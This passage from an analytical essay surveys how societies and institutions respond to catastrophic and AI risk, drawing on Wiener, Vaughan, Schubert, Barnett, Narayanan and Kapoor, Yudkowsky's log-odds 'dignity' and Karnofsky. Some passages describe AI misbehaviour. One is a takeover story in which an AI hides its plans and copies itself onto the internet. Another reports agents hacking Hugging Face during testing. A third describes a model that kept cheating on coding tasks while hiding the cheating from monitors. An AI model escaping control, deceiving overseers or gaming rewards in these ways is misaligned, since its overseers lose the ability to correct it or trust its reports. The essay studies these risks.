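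### Risks that are too rare to learn from

Some risks get too little attention even when one government could deal with them alone. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts these risks with the tragedy of the commons, in which people overuse a shared resource. A fishing village that empties its bay one year can agree on limits the next, because everyone has seen what happened. With a rare catastrophe, there may be no earlier case to learn from, and nobody may survive to learn from it.

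Wiener, a law professor, gives several reasons for the neglect. People judge a danger partly by how easily they can recall an example, and they can't recall something that has never happened. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a million deaths may move them less than one child trapped in a well. And the threat of punishment deters people less if the disaster would destroy the courts, or cause far more damage than the company responsible could pay for.

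Officials have little incentive to prevent rare catastrophes, and even less when voters can't imagine them. By Ord's estimates, the combined chance of catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war is about 0.2% a year, so an official who serves for four years has less than a 1% chance of seeing one in office. Money spent on prevention will almost certainly have no visible result before the next election, and voters won't reward spending against a danger they can't imagine.

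The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, such as a plane crash in the news. Wiener expects the public to worry less than experts about rare catastrophes. He also argues that the best reason to act early on these, however uncertain the odds, is that nobody can learn from experience. But he warns against acting on every frightening possibility, because a precaution can create another catastrophic risk. For example, a laboratory that collects dangerous viruses to prepare vaccines might leak one.

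Wiener's explanation depends partly on misperception, so it isn't purely about incentives. Rewarding an official for reducing a danger won't help much if the official doesn't believe the danger is real. Wiener's account also predicts a different pattern from Barrett's. Deflecting an asteroid on a known collision course takes a single best effort, and the danger is easy to picture, so both Barrett and Wiener would expect a response. If nobody has found the asteroid, one country could still afford the search, but Wiener would expect much less interest in it.

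### How an organisation gets used to danger

An organisation can learn the wrong lesson from long experience. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happened at NASA before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets had let hot gas escape.

Vaughan's 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, traces the problem to 1981, when engineers found that hot gas had unexpectedly damaged a ring on the shuttle's second flight. They investigated, concluded that the joint had enough margin to seal anyway, and approved further flights. When more rings came back damaged, they compared the damage with what they had already accepted and treated it as normal. Each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the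 company that made the boosters argued that the cold might stop the rings from sealing, but they couldn't prove it with the data they had, and managers overruled them.

Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and rejected the common explanation that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. In her account, the pressure to fly had shaped what everyone regarded as an acceptable risk, so nobody had to decide to endanger the crew.

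Her account fits poorly with the incentive view. NASA and its managers had strong reasons to avoid an explosion on live television. Schedules and budgets influenced the managers mainly by changing what looked safe to them. The pattern also returned after the disaster had exposed it. NASA redesigned the joint, but in 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia after foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the wing. Foam had come off on many earlier flights, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem.

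### What would count against the incentive view

Sandberg's rule that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them is the simplest form of the incentive view. The evidence for it is thin and comes from a comment under So8res's post, in which Sotala described from memory some research that Sandberg had once done. Besides chemical weapons and ozone-damaging chemicals, the only example Sotala recalled was human cloning, and all three bans more or less worked. Testing the rule would also require looking for unwanted things that governments failed to ban and popular things they banned successfully.

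Gain-of-function research may be an example of the former. LawrenceC thought banning it should be about as hard as banning chemical weapons, but governments didn't agree on a ban even after COVID-19. Mau's example, nuclear weapons, seems to be a partial exception in the other direction.

The incentive view can explain both cases. The few virologists who want to do the research care about it a great deal, while the billions who would be safer without it each have little reason to campaign. The superpowers wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons badly enough to coerce smaller states. Both explanations may be true, but if a ban can fail because a few people want something and succeed because a few powerful states don't want others to have it, the theory can fit almost any result.

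Olson avoided defining a small group as any group that manages to provide for itself, because then no case could have counted against his theory. He also warned that if we treat every act as self-interested, charity included, the theory becomes true by definition. Barrett is less careful when he calls the successes against smallpox and ozone depletion "relatively easy". In his own chapter, he puts the benefits of eradicating smallpox at 459 times the cost and quotes a history of the campaign, according to which it only narrowly succeeded.

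A fair test requires someone to write down who would gain, who would pay and what kind of good is at stake before anyone knows the outcome. The incentive view would then be in trouble if any of these turned out to be common:

- Countries keep to bans that they could profitably break without anyone finding out.
- A country that knows about a danger, can afford to remove it and would gain by doing so still does nothing.
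- Governments or companies behave the same way after the rewards and penalties change.
- Mutual restraint succeeds as often as single best efforts do.

The United States already seems to be a country that would gain by spending more on catastrophic risks but doesn't, unless Shulman and Thornley have overestimated what the money would achieve. A defender of the incentives view can reply that individual officials gain nothing from the spending, even if the country does. The defender should then also make predictions based on that reply, such as that spending will rise if officials can take credit for prevention before the next election.

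## The view that societies act once a danger becomes visible

People who forecast disasters often assume that a trend, such as population growth, will continue until it causes one. But other people can see the same trend, and some of them will try to stop it. The philosopher Stefan Schubert thinks forecasters often overlook this. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016), he used "sleepwalk bias" to mean the tendency to expect people to walk into a disaster that they would in fact work hard to avoid.

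His claim is about forecasters, so it doesn't contradict Olson or Barrett. Someone could accept everything they wrote about free riding and still think most predictions of doom are too gloomy.

### Sleepwalk bias

Marx expected the ruling classes to do too little to prevent a bloody revolution. Later writers expected environmental disasters and shortages of raw materials, and many people expected computers to fail at the start of 2000. Schubert thinks most or all of these dangers could have ended in catastrophe if people hadn't acted with "determination and ingenuity". He doesn't trace what anyone did in each case, and the first example is mixed, since Russia's rulers failed to prevent a revolution in 1917.

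Schubert suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. The other is that people confuse predictions with warnings. A doctor who tells a smoker "you'll be dead at sixty" may be predicting it, or may be warning that it will happen unless the smoker quits. If the smoker quits and lives to eighty, only the prediction was wrong. Schubert adds that a flat prediction may also prompt more action than a warning, because everyone knows that somebody will act. That gives worried people a reason to predict disaster outright, and their predictions later look too pessimistic.

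He presents the bias as only one of several reasons to be somewhat less worried about existential risk. People who study such risks have thought about them a lot, so they may have escaped the bias or even overcorrected for it. He also warns against relaxing, since optimistic forecasts too can be self-defeating if people respond by doing less.

A reader of the post compared this with a "law" from the cartoonist Scott Adams, who held that humanity always finds a way to avoid a slow-moving disaster it can see coming. Schubert replied that his own claim was weaker, because he thinks sleepwalking into disaster is rarer than people expect but may still happen quite often. One of Adams's examples was the avoidance of nuclear war. Another reader doubted that this counted, because the Cold War included several close calls and ended with a Soviet collapse that surprised everyone.

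The comments also list disasters that people failed to avoid. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. Hitler invaded the Soviet Union before he had finished fighting Britain, although many German generals had resolved never to fight on two fronts again. The Titanic carried too few lifeboats, and the crew didn't fill them even though the ship took over two and a half hours to sink. Traders took reckless risks before the 2008 financial crisis because they assumed central banks had solved the problem of recessions.

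Schubert asked whether these were only cases of sleepwalking, or also cases in which observers had wrongly expected someone to act. Only the second kind would be evidence of the opposite bias. The traders seem to be an example, since they relied on central banks to prevent a crash. But another reader pointed out that measuring a bias takes a representative sample of past predictions, which is hard to assemble, and not just a few examples from each side.

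After this exchange Schubert added five conditions that make sleepwalking more likely:

- The disaster arrives too fast for anyone to react.
- Nobody is sure that it will happen, or the people who could act can't easily observe it.
- People can observe it, but voters care more about other things.
- Conflict or free riding gets in the way.
- The problem turns out to be technically harder than people first thought.

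The fourth condition summarizes the incentive view. Schubert gave the 2008 crisis and "possibly AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can) as examples of the second. Anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view of AI would expect it to meet most of the five conditions, so the argument is less reassuring about AI than about dangers in general.

Schubert guesses that people don't distinguish enough between different kinds of danger. Suppose forecasters expect every danger to be neglected half the time, while neglect actually happens 80% of the time for hidden dangers and 10% of the time for visible ones. They will be too optimistic about hidden dangers and too pessimistic about visible ones. If most dangers are visible, they will be too pessimistic on average.

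### Forecasts that defeat themselves

Climate scientists face a dilemma when they speak in public. If their predictions frighten governments into cutting emissions, the worst of those predictions probably won't come true. But if their predictions already assume those cuts, governments may not be alarmed enough to make them. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests this is one reason scientists often sound gloomier in the popular media than in their papers.

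A small model makes the problem clearer. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 0.6 minus half of whatever probability forecasters announce.

| Announced chance | Resulting chance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose a disaster has a 0.6 chance of happening if nobody responds, and announcing a probability *p* prompts a response that lowers that chance by 0.5*p*. If forecasters ignore the response and announce 0.6, the chance falls to 0.3. If they announce 0, nobody responds and the chance stays at 0.6. Their forecast is accurate only if *p* = 0.6 − 0.5*p*, which gives *p* = 0.4.

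A comment under the post points out that an accurate forecast can always be announced if the response to it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true chance jump. If the response isn't continuous, there may be no accurate forecast. For example, a government might ignore any forecast below 0.5, which leaves the chance at 0.6, but cut the chance to 0.1 if the forecast is 0.5 or higher. No forecast is then accurate, because any forecast below 0.5 is too low and the rest are too high.

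An exaggerated forecast can reduce the danger more than an accurate one. Announcing a 0.4 chance of disaster leaves the chance at 0.4, whereas announcing certainty cuts it to 0.1. Experts therefore have a reason to exaggerate, at least until people notice. If the public learns to discount their forecasts, so that each one lowers the chance of disaster by only a tenth of the announced probability, even announcing certainty leaves the chance at 0.5.

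Conditional forecasts avoid the problem. An expert can say that the chance is 60% if nobody acts and 10% if governments do all they can, and both figures can be right whatever governments decide. Such forecasts also make disagreements easier to understand. If one person puts the risk from AI at 60% and another puts it at 10%, they may agree about the technology and differ only about what governments will do.

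If the model is right, past warnings are also harder to judge. When forecasters announce 0.6 for ten such dangers, about three disasters follow, and the forecasters look like alarmists even though six would have followed if they had told everyone not to worry. Ten false alarms would be followed by no disasters, and the people who raised them could claim credit for preventing them. Telling useful warnings from false alarms requires finding out what would have happened without the response, perhaps by looking at a country or company that didn't prepare. Schubert's examples support his claim only if the danger was real and the response removed it.

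### Barnett's case against an "inattentive humanity"

Matthew Barnett, who studies AI progress, made a similar argument about AI in November 2023. He thought many stories of AI disaster rested on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which governments do nothing serious about the danger and disaster follows unless a few safety researchers somehow prevent it.

One example is a scenario from the AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn, in which someone uses AI to make a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible. People understand oil spills and don't expect one to lead to many more, but the virus would come from a poorly understood technology that grows much more powerful every year.

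Barnett believed that the events of 2023 supported Schubert. He cited an executive order from President Biden, an international summit in Britain, a hearing in Congress and open letters from scientists, and a later section follows what became of the official measures. All this had happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had barely affected the economy. He expected the rules to become stricter as AI improved, for three reasons:

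1. People think ahead and often, though not always, listen to well-informed experts.
2. AI's abilities grow noticeably over years, so researchers have time to demonstrate what can go wrong.
3. Not wanting AI to kill everyone is a natural thing to care about.

In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky described a small team working in a basement on an AI that becomes able to reprogram itself, and he expected the resulting leap to take weeks or hours. Nobody outside the basement would have anything to respond to. Barnett thought this scenario now looked very unlikely. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky had used the basement to ask how few insights might be enough to build such an AI, not to predict how smooth the progress beforehand would be. On that reading, a sudden leap could still follow years of visible progress.

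Barnett took as a test case the worry that a deceptive AI could behave well in tests and badly afterwards. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had told him that he didn't expect regulators to adopt tests that would hold up against such an AI. Barnett disagreed, and put a probability on the United States adopting sensible requirements by 2035. He expected that if deception proved very hard to catch, researchers would show this and regulators would adapt.

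Barnett worried more about bad regulation than about no regulation. In 1998 Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act to crack down on copyright violations. The law also made it illegal to get around a digital lock, even without infringing copyright, and some critics think this discouraged research on cryptography and left computers less secure. He therefore wanted people who worry about AI to concentrate on the quality of the rules instead of campaigning to alarm the public.

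Some readers thought Barnett was relying on a trend that campaigners had helped to create. He replied that there was little point in predicting what would happen without them, since they would almost certainly be involved. That is a fair defence of his forecast, but it doesn't support his advice. If campaigns caused part of the response, people who follow the advice and stop campaigning will weaken that response.

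### Slow adoption as time to adapt

Barnett expects governments to act fairly soon. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments have more time than many people suppose. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

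"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes the invention of a method from its later use. Companies must turn the method into products, people must learn to use them, and industries must reorganise. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the invention. Electricity did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the work done in them. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

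Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to treat a doctor's earlier prescription of antibiotics as one sign of sepsis. The example shows why hospitals should be cautious about complex models, but also that some weren't cautious enough.

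Narayanan and Kapoor also reply to the argument that competition will make companies reckless. American garment makers, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and airlines all went through periods of competing at the expense of safety, because others bore much of the cost of accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor write that these periods ended when regulation made companies bear that cost themselves. They agree with the incentive view about why companies neglect safety, but they think governments know how to change the incentives.

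They cite social media as an example of slower regulation. People can see a car crash and ask who built the car, but researchers still argue about whether a recommendation algorithm harmed anyone. They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

The older industries are encouraging examples, but Narayanan and Kapoor chose them because regulation eventually worked. They date the unsafe competition in mining to the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, so regulation could also take a long time. Even after a terrible mine explosion, a country can still pass a mining law.

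Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that institutions are quick. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they note that air traffic control still depends on technology from the mid-twentieth century, despite the obvious drawbacks. Slow institutions may delay risky uses of AI, but they can also delay the response. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing to limit harm of any kind, because they doubt that anyone can foresee AI's effects on society. Their proposals include early warning systems, mandatory accident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In his slides, Narayanan writes of our preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

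That answer also depends on how capable AI becomes. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think it will become much more capable than people who use AI, so they expect people to remain able to control it. They also leave military AI out of their analysis.

### Too late, or aimed at the wrong danger

People can take a danger seriously and still act too late. When the Titanic hit the iceberg, everyone on the bridge could see the problem, but it was too late to add lifeboats. The same could happen with AI if useful measures take longer to prepare than the danger takes to grow. A law that takes five years to pass and enforce can't stop a catastrophe that becomes obvious only two years ahead. *Will AI Break the Internet?* (2026), an opinion piece that calls for a freeze on frontier AI development, makes this complaint about cybersecurity. AI can already find and exploit software flaws faster than people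 can fix them, and rushing the fixes risks causing outages too.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that regulators could act too late if AI were adopted very quickly, and they propose tracking the speed of adoption. But AI can cause harm before it is widely adopted. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026) that companies should be liable for what their agents do and should meet standards for running them. They are "cautiously optimistic" that, with enough investment, control can keep up with AI's abilities.

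Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames recent failures on faulty test environments, which years-old security standards could have prevented. This makes the danger sound manageable, but it also counts against the view that people act on dangers they can see, because the companies could have followed those standards and didn't.

Societies can also act on the wrong danger. Barnett expects governments to stop the most salient risks, but the risk from an AI that hides its intentions may not become salient until the AI is too powerful to stop. Rules against scams and biased chatbots would do little to reduce that risk. He grants that governments could act aggressively and still barely change the odds of extinction, either because they design the rules badly or because alignment is too hard for any normal amount of regulation to solve. He saw no strong evidence that it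 is that hard.

The best reply is that researchers can make a hidden danger visible. For example, they can build a model to deceive its testers and show officials how hard it is to catch. Resilience also helps, because a country with well-defended computer networks is safer even if its government guessed wrong about who would attack them.

Both replies assume that some time passes between the demonstration and the catastrophe. Legislators can correct a clumsy first law in five years, but probably not in five weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong about everything if AI becomes able to improve itself, which is also when governments would probably have the least time.

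## Dignity, and the view that a poor response may be enough

How well institutions will respond to a large risk is a separate question from how well they need to respond. A town with a badly built levee can still stay dry if the river doesn't rise very far. Yudkowsky thinks only an extraordinary response to AI would be enough, and he proposed a way to measure effort for people who agree with him and expect to fail. Karnofsky also expects a bad response, but he thinks humanity might survive anyway.

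### Dignity in bits

In his "death with dignity" post of April 2022, Yudkowsky measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, so a 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1 and a 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99. The base-2 logarithm of the odds is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds.

| Chance of survival | Log odds in bits | Chance after one more bit | Gain |
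|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 points |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2% | 1 point |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 points |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 points |
| 99% | 6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

A project that raises the chance of survival from 1% to 2% therefore earns about as much dignity as one that raises it from 50% to 67%, although the first adds one percentage point and the second adds 17. Plotted against the number of bits, the chance of survival forms an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steepest at 50%, which Yudkowsky calls the logistic success curve. He thinks humanity is so near the bottom of the curve that doubling its chance of survival would take it "from 0% to 0%" after rounding.

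In *Defence from extinction and log-odds*, Howes (2021) had already asked whether extinction risk has a natural scale. He starts from a model that multiplies the chance that a disaster begins by the chance that it spreads, and so on up to extinction. Halving any one of these chances halves the extinction risk, which adds about one bit to the log odds of survival when the risk is small.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disliked most of the wording of Yudkowsky's post and rejected most of its factual claims, but he liked the measure. If someone solved an important part of the alignment problem, Christiano might lower his estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, while Yudkowsky might lower his from 99% to 98%. Both changes are roughly one bit in log odds, so the two can agree on how useful the result is while disagreeing about how large the risk is.

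Christiano also gave a reason to expect research to add up in bits. Suppose alignment research has to reach some standard, and its quality follows a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) around an average. Raising the average by a given amount then adds the same number of bits, wherever the standard is.

### When more dignity means a worse chance

If you know the chance of survival and how each plan would change it, the plan that is best for dignity, measured in log odds, is always the best for probability too, because log odds rise whenever probability does. The two measures can rank plans differently when you don't know the current chance of survival.

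Suppose you think alignment is equally likely to be hard, with a 1% chance of survival, or moderate, with a 50% chance. You can fund one of two projects. Project A adds two bits, but only if alignment is hard. Project B adds one bit, but only if alignment is moderate.

| | Chance if hard | Chance if moderate | Average gain in bits | Average gain in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | 3.9% | 50% | 1 | 1.4 points |
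| Project B | 1% | 66.7% | 0.5 | 8.3 points |

Project A earns twice the dignity, but anyone who wants humanity to survive should fund project B.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out a stranger result, that someone who maximises expected log odds of survival can prefer not to learn something that might be useful. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, and you could find out which. Before you look, your overall chance is 0.55%. After you look, your log odds will on average match a chance of only about 0.32%.

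The best defence in the comments compares the problem to gambling. If you expect many more good bets, you shouldn't stake all your money on a 51% chance of doubling it, because a loss would keep you out of the later bets. Similarly, going from a 1% chance of survival to 50% takes 6.6 bits, each of which doubles the odds. The first bit adds only one percentage point, while the last adds about 17. A desperate plan that adds a point now but ruins the chance of later progress is therefore a mistake. On this defence, survival is still the goal, and bits measure progress towards it while the chance is low.

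The reader who raised the problem wasn't fully satisfied. If you expect to gain more bits later, your estimate today should already include them and be higher than 1%.

### Why anyone would want such a measure

Yudkowsky's first purpose is to keep people working. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, and thinks it almost certainly won't, gets little satisfaction from a good day's research. Dignity is a goal they can achieve. He advises against getting attached to the hope of survival, but not against trying, since giving up would lower the log odds of survival.

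Yudkowsky also wants to stop people from planning on convenient assumptions. A researcher might say that a scheme has to work because everyone is dead otherwise, and ignore the evidence against it. Yudkowsky warns that people who reason this way rarely stop at one assumption. If a plan depends on four independent assumptions that each have a 20% chance of being true, it has one chance in 625 of working, however promising it looks to someone who takes all four for granted. He thinks survival is more likely to come from a surprise that makes the problem easier, if people have kept their judgement and built up the skills to take advantage of the surprise. For the same reason, he opposes lying to the public and desperate acts that break ordinary ethics.

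You can still fund project B because alignment has an even chance of being moderately difficult, but it would be a mistake to ignore the possibility that it may be hard.

A commenter in a later discussion also suggested that when every plan seems to have no chance, people may still be able to tell which is more dignified. That helps them choose only if their sense of dignity follows the chance of survival more closely than their direct estimates do, and nobody in the discussion had evidence that it does.

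### Objections to the framing

The most upvoted reply to Yudkowsky came from a reader, AI_WAIFU, who said that aiming to die with dignity was emotionally "tantamount to giving up". AI_WAIFU didn't expect to fight as hard for dignity as for a future worth living in. But another reader wrote that the post had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, and a third was dismayed that it got so many votes. Bensinger recommended that people try several attitudes and keep whichever works for them.

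Jeffrey Ladish, in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepted Yudkowsky's strategy but wanted a different name for it. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, a losing player looks for "outs", the cards that could still win the game, and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish found this more motivating, because the player keeps trying to win without pretending that it's likely. An internet search for "dying with dignity" mostly turned up results about terminally ill people who choose to end their lives.

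Ladish also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. If enough researchers react like this, the forecast becomes more likely to come true. Schubert described the opposite effect, in which people prevent a disaster because it was forecast. Both can happen, perhaps at different levels of pessimism. A warning that disaster has a 60% chance gives people a reason to act, but at 99.9% they may conclude that nothing they do will matter. The evidence for both effects here is a handful of personal reports.

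Ladish's alternative has its own problem, which is that nobody can list the ways to survive advanced AI as a card player can list the cards left in the deck. Commenters worried that someone who mistook a reckless plan for the only out could ruin other outs they hadn't noticed. Very damaging plans are also much easier to think of than plans that solve the problem, so a few reckless people could outweigh many careful ones. Ladish also told readers not to rely on a convenient improbability, but thought a shortage of good plans was the bigger danger.

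Some of the disagreement came from uncertainty about whether Yudkowsky was joking. Bensinger posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed, saying that the pessimism and the advice were sincere. He said the only jokes were the title, which announced a new MIRI strategy, and the last answer, which half-pretended that the rest was an April Fool's joke. He also said that MIRI hadn't given up on reducing the risk and didn't require its researchers to think in terms of dignity.

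MIRI's researchers didn't all share Yudkowsky's view of the odds. In a survey Bensinger had run a year earlier, five of them put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. One more bit, which doubles the odds of survival, would raise the most hopeful researcher's chance of survival from 34% to 51%, but the least hopeful's only from 2% to 4%.

Yudkowsky later objected to the habit of asking people for their "p(doom)", or probability of an AI disaster. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reports his view that most people lack the training to give a meaningful number, and that the number works socially like an astrological sign. A reader, Orthonormal, replied that the habit was a predictable result of the dignity post, which had described success in terms of remote log odds.

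### The law of undignified failure

Yudkowsky also uses "dignity" in a prediction, that projects fail earlier and more foolishly than even their critics expect. He calls this the law of undignified failure. It is a claim about the world and could be false, whereas log odds are a unit of measurement and can only be useful or useless. It also differs from the law of continued failure, which is about what institutions do after a failure comes to light.

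Yudkowsky was already talking about dying with more dignity in early September 2021, in a chat published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. The law seems to have first appeared in writing later that month, when he commented on a document by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk. Yudkowsky applied the law there without defining it, so he may have used it before.

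He and Tallinn were discussing how an AI might take over. In the sophisticated story, the AI learns to hide its plans, secretly copies itself onto the internet and waits until it is almost sure to win. The law suggests that the AI wouldn't need to escape. Its operators would have ignored the early signs of plotting and felt relieved when the signs stopped. They would then give the AI all the computing power they could afford and connect it to a protein-making machine as soon as it asked.

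Yudkowsky added that the operators might not even have tried to fix the early plotting, and that they would probably find some way to fail that surprised him too. But he would expect somewhat more competence in the later steps from a project that had learned to read its AI's thoughts, because it would already have done something difficult.

Critics could test the law by writing down, before a project begins, how they expect it to fail and at what stage. Someone would later count how many projects failed earlier than predicted, how many failed later and how many succeeded. If six out of ten projects failed earlier, two failed later and two succeeded, that would be some support for the law. Looking only at disasters isn't a fair test, because investigators can usually find a simple mistake in the events leading up to one. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to fit the law, since Thallam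 thinks old security standards could have prevented it, but it is weak evidence unless someone had recorded beforehand that they expected a more sophisticated failure to come first.

The law also has a logical problem, because it can't remain true of the forecasts of someone who fully believes it. Yudkowsky says he doesn't change his mind in a predictable direction. If failures keep turning out more foolish than he expects, he should start to expect more foolish ones, until he is wrong about equally often in both directions. The law can still remain true of other people's forecasts.

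*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes the broader complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares's claims can't be tested. Matthew Barnett also made the case against an "inattentive humanity" discussed earlier. The three published the paper on the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose work critics say will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

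### Success without dignity

In 2023 Karnofsky described how humanity might avoid an AI takeover, which he called "success without dignity". He assumed that the field working on AI risk would barely grow in size or influence and would make no very surprising discoveries. Even then, he put the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10%. He didn't mean this to reassure anyone, and the estimate is consistent with a takeover risk of almost 90%.

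Yudkowsky measures dignity by the chance of survival, so "success without dignity" is nearly a contradiction by his definition. Karnofsky uses "dignity" for the quality of the effort. To separate the two, suppose the log odds of survival, in bits, equal the effort people make minus the difficulty of the problem. A poor effort of 3 bits gives a chance of survival below 1% if the difficulty is 10 bits, but 67% if it is 2 bits. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely would put the overall chance at about 34%, while expecting no more of institutions than Yudkowsky does.

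Karnofsky split the problem in two. The first part is to build an AI of roughly human ability that does what its developers intend. He thought this could turn out to be easy or extremely hard, depending on things nobody knew, such as how accurately people can judge an AI's behaviour in training and whether capable systems naturally develop ambitious goals. He also hoped fairly simple precautions would help. For example, developers could train some AIs to look for danger in others, or search hard for situations in which a model misbehaves.

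Developers then have to stop anyone else from releasing a more dangerous system. Safe AIs could help by doing alignment research, finding security flaws or demonstrating the danger in a way that persuades governments to act. Karnofsky hoped safe AIs would greatly outnumber unsafe ones. Alignment research wouldn't have to keep pace with AI development forever, since one cheap and lasting solution might be enough.

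He argues more generally that successful projects usually look like "dumpster fires" from close up. He saw this in organisations he helped to build, and he thinks the eradication of smallpox and the avoidance of nuclear war since 1945 were similarly untidy. He compares a poor response to a bednet with gaping holes. The holes don't prove that the net is useless, let alone that the person under it will get malaria.

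The comparison is a fair warning against jumping from "this is badly run" to "this will kill us". But it assumes that weak protection can reduce the danger. If a single mosquito were certain to get in and kill everyone in the house, a net with holes would be almost worthless. Yudkowsky thinks AI is like this, because one careless developer could be enough to kill everyone.

Karnofsky considers three objections:

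- AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that nobody has time to use safe human-level systems. He thought the gap might be only months, but that this could be long enough for AIs to do a lot of work.
- It may be hard to build even a human-level AI without giving it ambitious and dangerous goals. Soares believes this, and Karnofsky could imagine becoming about 70% confident of it himself if he thought about it much more.
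- Attack may be so much easier than defence that a few unsafe AIs could cause a catastrophe even when safe ones greatly outnumber them.

He found each plausible but less than 50% likely. Together, they could still make survival unlikely. If each had a 50% chance of being true, the three were independent and any one was fatal, humanity would have only a 12.5% chance of escaping all three. Karnofsky doesn't calculate his figure this way, but the result is close to his "above 10%".

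He also argues that a takeover is a fairly specific outcome, so people who are nearly certain of it should have to prove their case. Pessimists dislike this kind of reply. *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* cites the economist Robin Hanson's observation that outsiders tend to attack an unusual belief with broad arguments about its plausibility and seldom address the insiders' specific arguments. Its author, an alignment researcher who puts the risk at around 5%, instead answers Yudkowsky's arguments in detail. Someone with that estimate thinks the existing response to the risk is probably good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that keeping control of AI does not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

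Karnofsky says that people who think only a miracle can save humanity tend to value extra time and brilliant researchers with new ideas. He thinks many ordinary things could also help, such as better security, clear communication with the public and a good reputation with regulators. He suspects that some people like the miracle view because it excuses them from work they find unpleasant.

Whether he is right depends on how likely the easy case is. In the model above, where the difficulty is equally likely to be 2 or 10 bits, one more bit of effort raises the overall chance of survival by about 7 percentage points, almost all of it from the easy case. If the easy case has only a 1% chance, the same bit adds less than one percentage point, most of it from the hard case. Ordinary work does little by itself in that situation, and Yudkowsky's advice to prepare for a surprise looks better.

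### What has changed since 2023

Karnofsky thought the simplest route from the AI of early 2023 to very powerful AI looked fairly safe. Developers trained the best models mainly to predict text, and used only small amounts of reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for good results. He thought models would learn from the text to understand what people want, and that with so little reinforcement they would have few chances to learn that deceiving their supervisors earns rewards. He worried more about training that rewards the outcomes of long tasks without checking the steps. He noted that the most capable models had had little of this training, but guessed that the situation would get worse.

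In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, an experimental model it had trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems. The rewards depended on whether the final answer was correct and in the right format, and nobody graded the reasoning. This kind of training has since become a standard part of building advanced models.

One of the simple precautions also looks less dependable. Karnofsky had suggested training AIs on their own internal states, for example to penalise dishonesty. He saw that this might teach them to hide those states, but hoped that hiding would be too hard for a human-level system. In March 2025 researchers at OpenAI reported penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks. Under strong enough pressure, it went on cheating but stopped mentioning it. So a model well short of human ability in most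 respects had already learned to hide its plans, though this doesn't show that Karnofsky's idea would fail, because the experiment concerned written reasoning rather than internal states.

Hopes for company promises have weakened as well. *Have we already lost?* (2026) is by a member of the group that first proposed responsible scaling policies, under which companies commit to hold back more capable models until they have adequate safeguards. The author now doubts that such promises will hold when each company makes them alone, but still answers no to the title's question. This damages Karnofsky's case less than the changes in training do, because he assumed that alignment might be easy, not that companies would behave especially well. Outcome-based training is one of the things he expected to make alignment harder.

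## Whether groups that face a known danger act together

Yudkowsky, Olson and Schubert disagree about what people do when they face a known danger. Laboratory experiments can test part of this disagreement, because researchers can put many groups in the same danger and change one condition at a time.

### The smoke-filled room

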